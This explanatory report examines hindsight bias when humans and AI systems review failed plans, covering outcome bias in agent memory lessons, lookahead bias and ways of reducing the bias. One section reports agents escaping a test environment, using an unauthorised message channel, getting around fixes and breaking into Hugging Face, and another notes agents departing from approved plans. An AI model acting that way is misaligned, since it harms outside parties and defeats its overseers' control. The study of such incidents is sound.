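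On four of the five sets of tasks, notes that claimed failure misled the judges more than notes that claimed success. This matters for informed reviews, where the note always claims failure. However, the experiment measures deference to a false claim about whether the work succeeded, whereas in an informed review the plan really did fail. The judges also weren't asked whether an earlier reviewer could have foreseen a problem.

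In a related test, Brown and colleagues asked one judge which kinds of error a failed run contained. The judge's answers changed much more when a note told it that a particular error was present than when a note told it to check for that error. So "the schedule caused the failure" is likely to influence an AI reviewer more than "check the schedule", although both direct it to the same line of the plan.

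### Files that someone rewrote afterwards

A file can reveal the outcome without mentioning it. Medical tests for AI systems often use case descriptions that a person or another model wrote from hospital records after doctors had settled on a diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much easier this hindsight makes the diagnosis.

Four language models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses for the same 1,053 emergency patients, using different descriptions of each patient. One description contained what staff had recorded on arrival, such as the main complaint and blood pressure, plus the patient's earlier medical history. Another was a summary of the kind existing tests use, written by a model from the hospital record. It described the patient before admission, and a filter had rejected any summary that stated the diagnosis. The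 last was the patient's history as written in the discharge summary.

| Description of the patient | Correct diagnoses | With diagnosis names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded on arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary written afterwards | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered all three figures but left the gaps between them almost unchanged. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena" (black stools) in patients with gut bleeding. The gaps were slightly smaller in a second group of 1,091 patients, at 11.1 and 18.1 points.

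The gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The database has no notes from the doctor who first questioned the patient, and that doctor may well have asked about black stools. Some details that seem to come from hindsight could therefore have been available on the first day. Zhu and colleagues can't separate these from details an author selected because the diagnosis was already known.

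Selecting a few true facts can give away an answer, as when Ling corrected many wrong diagnoses by adding the one fact that the model had ranked first in hindsight. The same could easily happen if, after the failure, an engineer summarised the November backup plan for a blinded re-review as "A scheduler copies the database every night at 02:30 local time." Every word is true and comes from the plan, but the summary leaves out the encryption, the disk space and the other details that competed for the first reviewer's attention. Reviewers should therefore get the original documents, even if they are long and untidy.

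Zhu and colleagues also tested a leak that designers of medical AI tests try hard to prevent. When an AI system orders a blood test that the real patient never had, a simulator makes up the result, often with access to the diagnosis. Giving the simulator the diagnosis changed how strongly the results pointed to the answer by at most 1.4 points. The summaries had a much larger effect, though they barely changed the ranking of six AI agents. A test with this flaw may still show which of two systems is better but overstate how much either would catch.

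### Lessons written after bad luck

Many AI agents write short lessons after a task and read them before the next one. If they treat every failure as evidence of a bad decision, they may learn to avoid decisions that were sound. Judging a decision by its result is called outcome bias, and Nakayashiki designed an experiment to measure whether it affects a later choice.

The experiment used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task came with two tools that did the same job at the same cost and a log of their past results. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's rate to 202 of 241 (83.8%), so it would still clearly be the right choice.

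A model first read the record of a run in which an agent had used one of the tools, and wrote a lesson. Nakayashiki had assigned the run's success or failure in advance. The instructions for writing lessons came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the previous run's result and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run. The note was either a lesson or an irrelevant fact about the task.

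After the better tool had failed by chance, the eleven models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases with the irrelevant fact and in 11.6% with the lesson from that failure. After it had succeeded, they chose the worse tool in 0.1% of cases with either note. Nakayashiki's main measure compares the effect of failure with and without the lesson:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The lesson contained no new evidence, because the model already had the log and knew about the failure. When Nakayashiki paired the same lesson with a report that the better tool had succeeded, models chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The lesson therefore worked in combination with the reported failure. The experiment can't show whether the advice mattered or whether reading about the failure twice would have been enough.

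Some of these choices may have been reasonable. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the logs that included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where a failure could be read as a sign that the better tool had developed a fault.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added an instruction to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome. The second used the same instructions after success and failure, and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure, for the six models with the largest effects and for all eleven.

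| Model | Ordinary lesson | Lesson that judges the decision | Same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
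| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used to calculate the main measure. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of about 5 and 3 points. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences could come from how the models write lessons or from how they use them.

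Lucky successes did little harm. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank instructs the writer to explain why a failed run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something was wrong with the decision. Organisations often ask the same questions after a failed plan.

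Asking the writer to judge the decision cut the overall rate by about a third, but it hardly helped Kimi K3 and didn't help Mistral Large 4. The experiment included only failures caused by bad luck, so it doesn't show whether the new instructions would also suppress useful lessons. The failed backup, by contrast, revealed a real flaw in the schedule, and an AI reviewer that wrote "nothing needs to change" would have learned too little from it. Nobody has replicated the study yet.

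### Outcomes remembered from training

Economists have studied the second route most closely, because they often test language models on old news. They call it lookahead bias, which is the use of information from after the date being judged. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) tested for it using events that nobody could have predicted from the text provided. They found signs of it when models identified companies' risks from earnings calls and predicted election winners from candidates' biographies.

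Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, first circulated in December 2025, measure what a model remembers by giving it almost nothing to work with. They name a company and a date and ask whether its share price went up or down that day. The model may answer "unknown". The measure of recall is the total probability that it gives to the other two answers:

recall = P(up) + P(down)

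In July 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Average recall was well above zero for the years covered by the model's training data and fell almost to zero right after that data ended in December 2023.

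Recall alone doesn't show that the model uses its memory when it makes a forecast. Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether its forecasts were more accurate where recall was higher, using this equation:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × recall + *d* × (forecast × recall)

A positive *d* means that a forecast predicts the outcome better when the model's recall is higher. When Llama rated news headlines, a rating one step better predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall added 0.067 percentage points to this, or about a third. For forecasts of companies' investment from earnings calls, it added about 12%.

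In both tests, *d* was no longer significant after the training data ended, as expected if there were lookahead bias. This is fairly weak evidence, because by then recall was close to zero for nearly every company and so varied little. The sudden fall in recall is stronger evidence of lookahead bias.

*Discussion* (2026), a set of conference slides on the paper, also notes that a model might remember an outcome without using it in the forecast, or might fail to recall it from a date but remember it when it reads the headline. Details in a plan could prompt recall in the same way. A model asked what went wrong at a certain company in March may recall nothing, then recognise the incident when it reads about the 02:30 job. The slides suggest comparing forecasts with and without the company's name to see whether including it shifts the forecast towards the outcome the model recalls.

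Jia tested whether a date alone can lead a model to recall what happened later. Jia gave models 258 monthly sets of American economic data, each limited to figures published by that month, and had them predict whether markets would rise or fall. Jia compared predictions from the same data with and without a date, and also tested false dates that were 66 months off. Eliseev and Seleznev used false dates for a similar purpose in *Fake Date Tests*.

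The main measure was how much more often a model predicted falling markets in crisis months, such as late 2008, than in calm years, such as 2014. If adding the date widens this gap, the model is using prior information about the period. The gap widened for all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but for none of the three older models for which Jia could measure it. Predictions also followed the false dates, so a model could become more likely to predict a fall from ordinary data if it was labelled "September 2008".

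Hindsight can bias a model even if it doesn't remember a specific outcome. It may only know that 2008 was a bad year. That could still compromise a blinded re-review, because a date in the header of an engineering file may be enough to make the model look for a particular disaster.

Jia also found that the date after which models stop recalling outcomes varied by 22 months between developers, and was as much as eight months earlier than the developer had reported. One model may therefore already know about a failure that is new to another. Models may also have seen some of the repairs in Foresight-SWE during training, because they come from public software such as Pytest. If so, their scores overstate their foresight.

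### Separating leaked facts from biased judgments

Suppose two hypothetical models review many plans with the 02:30 flaw, which 15 of 100 competent engineers name in blinded trials. Researchers record how often each model names the flaw without help, both for failures that happened before its training data ends and for failures that happened after. For the later failures, they also ask each model to estimate how many of 100 engineers would name the flaw, and they tell it about the failure in only half of the cases.

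| | Names flaw: failure before training ended | Names flaw: failure after training ended | Estimate for engineers: outcome withheld | Estimate for engineers: outcome given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 15% | 15 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Model B | 15% | 15% | 15 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

Suppose Model A catches flaws in old plans because its training data described them, yet correctly estimates that most engineers would miss them. It has no hindsight bias, but the leaked facts should worry an organisation that wants to know how many flaws a model will catch. Model B has no useful leaked facts, but when told about a failure, it triples its estimate of how many engineers would have foreseen it. This hindsight bias should worry an organisation that uses a model to judge whether a reviewer was careless.

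A question about the clock change gives away the flaw, so the researchers could show every model the same five possible flaws and ask how many engineers would name each one. In half of the sessions, they would also tell the model which flaw caused the failure. In some of those, they could give a false answer, as Fischhoff did with his participants, to check whether the estimate rises for any flaw they blame.

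This test has to use failures that happened after the model's training ended. If the model learned the outcome in training, that could inflate both of its estimates equally, including the one it makes when the researchers withhold the outcome. The difference between the estimates would then be zero, and the model would appear to have no hindsight bias.

Comparing a model's detection rates on failures from before and after its training cutoff has a weakness, because newer plans may contain harder flaws. A second model with an earlier cutoff can help account for this. Suppose the newer model identifies 50% of the flaws in failures that occurred between the two cutoffs, and the older one identifies 25%. For failures after both cutoffs, the figures are 35% and 25%. The newer model leads by 25 points when its training data could include the outcome and by 10 points when it couldn't, which suggests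 that about 15 of the 25 points come from exposure to the outcome in training.

*What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind in which GPT-2, a model from 2019, rated the same summaries as current models. The paper cautions that the models also differ in quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate hindsight. GPT-2 also has no information about later events, but a newer model wrote the summaries, so any hindsight in the text could still affect GPT-2's ratings.

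Researchers can also change the plan. If they raise the site in the TEPCO file from 10 to 20 metres, a 15.7-metre wave no longer reaches it. If a model's review still predicts that this wave will flood the plant, the prediction probably comes from training data about Fukushima. In the backup plan, they could move the job to universal time and check whether the review still lists 02:30 as a problem.

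Failures that happen after a model's training cutoff remain the cleanest test of its foresight, provided that the model has no search tool. If several models are compared, the failures must come after the latest cutoff among them. Few such failures are available at first, and each set becomes less useful as developers train new models on later text. Software projects could regularly supply more, because they discover new defects all the time.

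## What a missed flaw shows about reviewers and about AI-generated plans

A critic would be wrong to ignore the evidence from a failure. The missing backup plainly shows that the schedule was defective, but it is less clear what it shows about the reviewer.

### When hindsight is reasonable

The philosopher Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argued that people who revise their view of earlier evidence after learning the outcome are often reasoning correctly. He defines hindsight bias as being more confident that evidence supported a conclusion when one knows the conclusion is true. Psychologists usually call this an error because evidence can mislead and a later event can't change what the evidence supported. Hedden accepts both points but gives two reasons why learning of the event can still reasonably change someone's estimate of that support.

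The outcome is some evidence of what the people involved knew. A juror in a train derailment case reads a summary, but a long-serving railway employee had seen the track. Evidence is more often accurate than misleading, so the derailment makes it more likely that the employee had seen signs of danger.

The outcome can also help someone who has all the evidence but is unsure what it shows. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other gives 0.1%. He has no idea which is right, so he estimates the risk at 50%. If he then hears that an exposed person got the cancer, he should be almost sure that the first version was right. His estimate of the risk that the data had indicated all along should rise from 50% to 99.8%.

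A perfect reasoner would arguably have known the right formula from the start. Hedden doubts that even a perfect reasoner could always be certain of such things, and adds that people who are uncertain should still let the outcome guide them. He doesn't defend every case of hindsight bias, because people can revise their judgments too far, or revise them because it protects their self-esteem.

Dorst, in *Only fools avoid hindsight bias* (2024), extended the argument to people's memories of their own opinions. If P(*e*) is the probability that a person gave to an event *e* beforehand, and E is his best estimate of that number, the shift in hindsight is

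E(P(*e*) | *e*) > E(P(*e*))

Once a person learns that an event happened, his estimate of how likely he had thought it was goes up. Dorst shows that this follows from probability theory if the person is unsure how confident he was and thinks that his opinions tend to be right. He doesn't claim that the shifts people make are the right size. Commenters objected that someone who stated a probability has nothing left to estimate. One added that learning the answers after an exam doesn't entitle anyone to say he knew them during it. Dorst agrees that the shift is irrational for someone who knows exactly what he thought. A reviewer's written comments from November therefore leave much less room for a reasonable shift than a vague memory would.

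In a 2024 reply, Gerken said that psychologists have often recognised the principles behind Hedden's argument, according to an abstract in PhilArchive's *Citations of: Hindsight bias is not a bias*. In 1975, for example, Fischhoff allowed for legitimate learning. His students' inflated guesses about how others had answered still look like error, although many of the endings they were given were false and they had no reason to suspect it. In *Finding Error* (2003), the legal scholar Sanchirico thought that hindsight bias about other people does affect decisions, but that researchers had not properly separated it from the rational use of outcomes.

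Hedden's argument applies less widely to plan review than to a trial about a railway, because it concerns how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion that somebody was considering. If a colleague had asked the November reviewer whether the 02:30 job would run on the last Sunday in March, he might have worked out the answer, and the failure can reasonably make a critic more confident that he could have. The failure is much weaker evidence of whether he would have thought of the question.

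The critic also knows that a reviewer read the plan and did not name the flaw. That should usually lower his estimate of how easy the flaw was to find, but hindsight bias raises it instead. Suppose he is sure that the reviewer was competent and careful, and thinks it equally likely that 80% or 20% of such reviewers would have named the flaw. His best estimate before he hears about the miss is 50%. A miss is four times as likely if the true figure is 20%, so he should now give that figure a probability of 80%, which lowers his best estimate to 32%.

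### One miss by one reviewer

A critic is rarely sure that the reviewer was careful. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) works out when a court should treat a bad outcome as evidence against the person who made the decision. In its example, half of 200 decisions are bad. Three-quarters of the bad decisions have bad outcomes, as do a quarter of the good ones. A bad outcome therefore raises the probability that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%.

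Wittlin argues that an outcome is evidence that somebody judged a risk unreasonably only if it suggests that the judgment was wrong, and being wrong suggests that it was unreasonable. She discusses a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain for a day that stays dry. If the weather did something no meteorologist of the time could have explained, good forecasters would have been wrong as often as bad ones, so the dry day is no evidence that this forecaster judged the risk unreasonably.

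A missed flaw easily meets Wittlin's first requirement, because the reviewer approved a defective plan. Whether it meets the other depends on how often careful reviewers miss such flaws. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

P(careless | miss) = P(careless) × P(miss | careless) ÷ P(miss)

Here P(miss) is the share of all reviews, careful and careless, that miss the flaw. Suppose 10% of reviews are careless and these catch 20% of flaws like this one. In 1,000 reviews of flawed plans, 100 are careless, and 80 of those miss the flaw. The table shows how the result changes with the share of flaws that the 900 careful reviews catch.

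| Careful reviews that catch the flaw | Careless reviews that miss it | Careful reviews that miss it | Probability that a miss came from a careless review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80 | 630 | 11% |
| 40% | 80 | 540 | 13% |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 95% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

If careful reviewers catch only 30% of such flaws, the miss is almost no evidence of carelessness, because it raises the probability that the reviewer is careless only from 10% to 11%. If they catch 80%, the probability rises to 31%. That may justify a closer look at how the reviewer works, but he is still more likely to be careful than careless.

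Hindsight bias distorts the first column, the detection rate of careful reviewers. A manager may know exactly how many of his reviewers are careless and do the arithmetic correctly, but he has to estimate that rate himself, after somebody has shown him the flaw. In the mammography studies, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the share of cancers that reviewers called visible or missed. If it also doubled the manager's estimate, from 40% to 80%, the probability he assigns to the reviewer being careless would rise from 13% to 31% without any new information about the reviewer.

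Repeated misses are better evidence of carelessness than a single miss, but the evidence builds slowly if the flaws are hard to find. If careful reviewers catch such flaws 30% of the time and careless ones 20%, a reviewer would have to miss ten different flaws in a row to raise the probability that he was careless from 10% to about 30%. A record of how he worked can settle the matter much faster. The manager hardly needs the failure as evidence if the record shows that the reviewer had the file open for four minutes and ticked every box on the checklist.

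In *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, Pelled (2023) argues that courts should ignore the outcome in most cases, even assuming that they revise their probabilities rationally. He argues that using it skews the court's view of what the person did and distorts the incentive to comply with the legal standard. He makes an exception where the law otherwise gives people too little reason to comply.

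### The flaws that get through

People form their idea of what reviewers miss from the flaws that got through, which are not typical of flaws in general. Suppose a set of plans contains 50 easy flaws, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers then miss 5 easy flaws and 45 hard ones, so 90% of the missed flaws are hard, compared with half of all the flaws in the plans.

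After the failures, someone names each of those 50 flaws, and each then looks easy to spot. A manager who reads the incident reports could conclude that his reviewers keep missing simple flaws, even though they caught nine out of ten, because he never saw reports about the ones they caught.

Selection can also make review look worse than it is. If equally good reviewers examined the 50 remaining flaws without knowing the outcome, they would catch about 4.5 of the easy ones and 4.5 of the hard ones, or 18%. The original reviewers caught 50% of all the flaws. A blinded re-review of failed plans therefore gives a fair estimate for the flaws in those plans, but 18% is far too low as an estimate of the share of all flaws that review catches.

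The same thing happens when an AI system checks its own draft before anyone else sees it. If it finds and repairs flaws at these rates, most of the easy ones are gone by the time the reviewer receives the plan. A second AI system with the same strengths and weaknesses might have caught 50% of the flaws in the raw draft, but it would catch only 18% of those left in the revised one. Self-checking improves the plan, but an organisation that measured its reviewer on raw drafts would overestimate the share of flaws it catches in finished plans.

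### Better reviewers, and more of them

An organisation that blames its reviewers for a missed flaw will want better ones or more of them. If each reviewer has a probability *p* of catching a flaw, and one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers catches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Hindsight bias distorts this calculation by inflating *p* and obscuring the possibility that nobody would have found the flaw. The table compares three situations.

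| Flaws in the plans | One reviewer | Five reviewers | Twenty reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching any flaw | 80% | Over 99.9% | Practically 100% |
| Each reviewer has a 20% chance of catching any flaw | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| Half are invisible to everyone; 40% chance of catching each of the rest | 20% | 46% | Just under 50% |

Someone who thinks a careful reviewer catches 80% of flaws will expect five reviewers to catch nearly every flaw. If the true figure is 20%, five reviewers miss a third of the flaws. If that 20% is an average over flaws reviewers can see and flaws they can't, five reviewers miss more than half, and adding another fifteen hardly helps.

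An organisation can find out which of the lower rows describes it by having two people review the same plans independently. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting any given flaw, both will spot about 4 of every 100 flaws. If half the flaws are invisible to both reviewers and each has a 40% chance of spotting any of the rest, both will spot about 8. So if two reviewers find the same flaws more often than chance would predict, there may be other flaws that neither can see.

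If half of the flaws are invisible to reviewers, even a perfect reviewer will catch only 50% of flaws on average. Raising the chance of catching a visible flaw from 40% to 80% doubles the average detection rate from 20% to 40%. To get past 50%, the organisation has to make more of the flaws visible, for example by letting reviewers run tests.

Independence is especially doubtful among AI reviewers. Five copies of one model have the same training and will probably overlook many of the same things. Different models may also overlook the same things, as when all eleven in Foresight-SWE failed on the library that reads a generator twice.

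### From an obvious flaw to safety by review

People seldom spell out how they get from one embarrassing miss to confidence in review. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this.

1. *The flaw is obvious.* It is, to anyone who has just heard about it. This describes how the flaw looks now.
2. *A careful reviewer would have found it.* Nobody can tell this from the look of the flaw. It takes a blinded re-review, or some other evidence from before the failure.
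3. *The reviewer who missed it was not careful enough.* This may be false even if most careful reviewers would have found the flaw. At a detection rate of 80%, the probability of carelessness in the example was still only 31%.
4. *The other flaws in AI-generated plans are like this one.* People know about the flaws that have already caused visible trouble. The defects in Foresight-SWE took a median of 88 days to repair, and some flaws may never come to light because the circumstances that trigger them never occur.
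5. *Better reviewers, or more of them, would find nearly all of these flaws.* This needs a high detection rate for every kind of flaw, and reviewers who don't all miss the same ones.
6. *Once reviewers have found the flaws, the plan is safe to carry out.* Somebody still has to tell the real flaws from the false alarms and repair them without adding new ones. The AI agent also has to follow the plan that the reviewers approved.

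AI agents don't always follow the plan a user approved. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 6,623 complaints about AI agents in 163,487 Reddit posts. Of those complaints, 763 (11.5%) were about agents that departed from the expected course, such as an approved plan. People post about what annoys them, so 11.5% isn't an estimate of how often agents do this. Reading the plan more carefully would not have prevented those failures.

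The most damaging mistake is inferring from "the flaw is obvious" that "a careful reviewer would have found it". This leads people to overestimate how often reviewers find flaws, and their confidence in using better reviewers, or more of them, rests on that overestimate. Someone who started from a measured detection rate of 30% would probably not claim that review makes plans safe.

Review may work very well for some plans, even if the argument for relying on it is bad. For example, a plan for storing files on a disk has flaws that anyone can find by multiplying. How safe a plan needs to be also depends on how much harm one remaining flaw would do. Catching 70% of flaws may be plenty if the company can restore a lost day of orders from its payment records, but it may be far too little for a step that nobody can undo.

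### Reviewers that can search for longer

The best reply to this pessimism is that an AI reviewer could search for much longer than the reviewer in November, who had three minutes for each of his forty worries. It could spend an hour on each, or start with a list of four thousand, and it wouldn't skip the last hundred out of fatigue. Many flaws may be hard to find only because nobody has time to look for them. If so, a longer search would move them from the hard half to the easy half.

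This is plausible for flaws that follow from the document or from facts the system can look up, but less so when the system can't look up the decisive fact, such as the time zone of a machine in a locked office. A longer search also produces more objections. If the system checks for 4,000 possible problems and wrongly reports 1% of them, the planner receives 40 false alarms about a single plan. The system may be able to dismiss many of them by running a test, but then part of its success comes from testing rather than reading.

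Researchers could test the reply by giving one AI system the same mix of failed and sound plans several times, with no memory of earlier attempts and longer to search each time. The failures would have to be ones it couldn't have learned about in training. If searching ten times as long raised the detection rate from 20% to 45%, and a hundred times as long raised it to 70%, while the false-alarm rate stayed near 5%, that would be strong evidence for the reply. If the detection rate levelled off at 50% however long the system searched, it probably couldn't find the remaining flaws from those documents.

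The researchers should also report which flaws the system found. If human reviewers already catch 50 of 100 flaws, an AI reviewer that finds 30 others brings the total to 80. One that finds the same 50 adds nothing, although its detection rate is higher.

The experiments so far only partly support the reply. Self-review and checklists helped some models, but the experiments did not measure false alarms on sound work.

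### How noticeable failures seem to people who have had them

People who decide how much to rely on review have often seen AI agents go wrong. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of such agents. Each participant read one roughly 150-word scenario for each of five kinds of failure, out of 23 in the study, and rated from 1 to 5 how easy the failure would be to notice.

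The survey produced 365 ratings. In 187 cases the participant had experienced that kind of failure, in 114 they had not but thought it plausible, and in 64 they thought it implausible. Ratings from the plausible group were 0.48 points lower than those from the experienced group, after the researchers allowed for differences between participants and between kinds of failure. Ratings from the implausible group were 0.34 points lower than the experienced group's, a difference that could be due to chance.

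This fits hindsight bias, since people may overestimate how easy a failure was to spot once it has been explained to them. But the data are correlational, and other explanations also fit. Experience may teach people what to look for. Also, people can only report failures they noticed, so those who are good at noticing a failure are more likely to say they have had it. The researchers did not test whether anyone would have noticed a failure while it was happening, so the survey can't show whose ratings were more accurate.

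Participants also rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). If they are right, oversight will tend to miss the failures that matter most. Participants may instead have rated some failures as serious because those failures sounded hard to notice.

Before reading any scenarios, the 73 participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the sort the researchers were studying, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Once they read the scenarios, each of the 23 was familiar from experience to at least one participant. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology recognised it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. If people struggle to recall failures they have experienced, reviewers will probably find it even harder to think of failures that haven't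 happened yet.

### OpenAI's warning signs in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its August technical report, states that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message channel and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on duty traced it to the agents and decided that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again.

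OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, turned this into a claim about prevention, which needs more evidence. An earlier response might have been another repair like the one in July, which the agents got around within days.

The observations from May are strong evidence because they date from before the break-in. Colleagues had already watched agents leave the test environment, so it took no unusual foresight to expect that they might do it again. It was harder to foresee that they would go on to attack another company. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message channel or understand its significance. If that is right, a fair test would show reviewers the May observations when they judge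 the company but not when they judge those leaders. More careful leaders would still have needed somebody to pass the information on.

The alert of 27 June is more like a missed flaw, because people looked at the evidence and judged it acceptable. Deciding whether they were careless would require knowing their reasons and how many equally strong alerts had come to nothing. A critic complains in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

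OpenAI also searched its older training records and found that agents had increasingly tested the limits of their environment during one training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. It did this search after improving its monitoring system with what it learned from the incident, so the result does not show what the company's monitors could have caught in May. OpenAI could test that by running the May version of its monitoring on the same records, mixed with records from uneventful runs, and counting the alarms in each group.

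Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. If a company now wrongly assumes that its test environment will contain a model, it will find it much harder to argue that the failure looks foreseeable only in hindsight.

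## Ways of reducing hindsight bias and how well they work

The easiest way to reduce hindsight bias is just to tell critics to be careful. Other methods have critics write or read something extra before they judge, and the most demanding involve collecting evidence before anyone knows the outcome.

### Warnings, money and appeals to try harder

Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, tested a fairly thorough warning. In one experiment, 109 paid volunteers saw 27 general-knowledge questions, each with two answers and the correct one circled. They had to state the probabilities they would have assigned if they hadn't seen the circle.

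One group got only these instructions. A second group also read that their answers were extremely important and that they should give the task as much attention as they could. A third group read a warning that people exaggerate how much they would have known, with a numerical example. They also read that they should remember any reasons they might have had for choosing the wrong answer, but should not overcorrect.

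| Group | Average probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Had not seen the answers | 52.6% |
| Saw the answers | 62.2% |
| Saw the answers, urged to work hard | 61.8% |
| Saw the answers, warned about the bias | 63.1% |

Neither instruction made any real difference, since the three groups who had seen the answers differed by only 1.3 points. The figure for people who hadn't seen the answers comes from an earlier experiment.

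Camerer and colleagues still found hindsight bias when they paid people for accuracy. In Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial, the judge's reminder about hindsight barely changed the verdicts.

A critic who is warned about hindsight bias still doesn't know how far to lower his estimate. If he thinks a reasonable reviewer would have given the backup a 31% chance of failing, and the reviewer would actually have said 2%, he has to subtract 29 points. But he could subtract five and sincerely believe he had allowed for hindsight.

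### Thinking of other outcomes

A more promising approach is to make people consider how things could have gone differently. In their 1977 experiments, Slovic and Fischhoff had people read about scientific studies. Those who knew a study's first result were more confident that repeating the study would give the same result. The effect shrank when they had to consider how the research could have turned out otherwise.

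In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) asked 194 neuropsychologists to read a case history and estimate the probability of three diagnoses. Some made their estimates without knowing the answer. Others were told that one diagnosis was correct and estimated what they would have said beforehand. In this second group, hindsight bias was less common among those who also had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be correct.

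The volunteers Fischhoff warned received similar advice about the wrong answers but didn't have to write anything. This fits Kamin and Rachlinski's suspicion that just thinking about alternatives is not enough, though the studies also differed in their materials and participants.

Asking people to list many ways an event could have turned out differently can increase their hindsight bias. In an experiment published in 2002, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten. Those asked for ten found the task hard and showed more hindsight bias than those asked for two. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have ended any other way.

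A manager who uses this method after a plan fails has to choose the alternatives carefully. If he asks a critic for ten ways the 02:30 copy might have run after all, the critic will probably give up after three and feel surer than before that the failure was obvious. Asking for two other problems that looked at least as serious in November, with a reason for each, would be more useful. The critic might write that the second machine was nearly full and that nobody had ever tried restoring from a copy. Those problems also needed the reviewer's time, so they are directly relevant to whether he should have reached the schedule.

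### A second ending or an expert's figure

Kneer and Skoczen compared several remedies using the same stories in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*. Their ten preregistered experiments had 2,043 participants in all. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

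Participants estimated how likely a flood had been. The measure of negligence was how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the farmer should have been aware of a substantial risk. They also rated how much blame and punishment she deserved. The table gives the difference in ratings between the two endings as *d*. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

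| Procedure | Chance of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending, no remedy | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimate the chance before reading the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learn which happened | 0.29* | 0.12* | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert puts the chance at 5% | 0.10* | 0.28* | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Judge two farmers side by side, one with each ending | 0.03* | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

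Estimating the risk before learning the outcome helped least. The outcome's effects on people's judgments were somewhat smaller than without a remedy, but the difference could be due to chance. Learning the outcome still changed people's answers, even though they had estimated the probability minutes earlier.

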